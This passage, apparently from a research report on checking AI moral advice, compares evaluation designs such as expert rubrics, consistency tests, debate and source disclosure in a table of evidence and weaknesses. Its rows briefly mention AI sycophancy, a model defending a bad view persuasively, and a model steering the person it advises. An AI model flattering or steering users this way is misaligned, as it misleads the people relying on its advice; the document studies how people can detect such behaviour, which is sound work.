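These designs catch different mistakes, because a rubric can reveal omissions in a single answer and a consistency test can reveal instability across several. A developer could reasonably use both before asking people which answer they prefer. There is much less evidence for the procedures that users would follow themselves.

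| Design | What people still have to judge | Best evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rubrics | What a good answer must contain | Experts have written them for 1,000 dilemmas | Experts disagree about how to weigh the points |
| Consistency tests | Whether a detail matters morally | They expose unstable verdicts without an answer key | A consistent adviser can be wrong |
| Debate | Which side has the better case | It helped people with factual questions | The test on moral questions used an AI judge |
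| Critical questions | Whether a reply meets an objection | They exposed contradictions and false premises | A model can defend a bad view well |
| Written principles | What the model should value | Sycophancy fell after training that used them | Values conflict in hard cases |
| Recording one's own view first | Whether the advice adds a good reason to change it | Similar procedures reduced over-reliance in a food task | People dislike them and may become stubborn |
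| Questions or several perspectives | The whole decision | Very little | The model can still steer the person |
| Disclosing the source | How much the source should matter | It modestly changes which advice people choose | It often leaves the advice just as influential |
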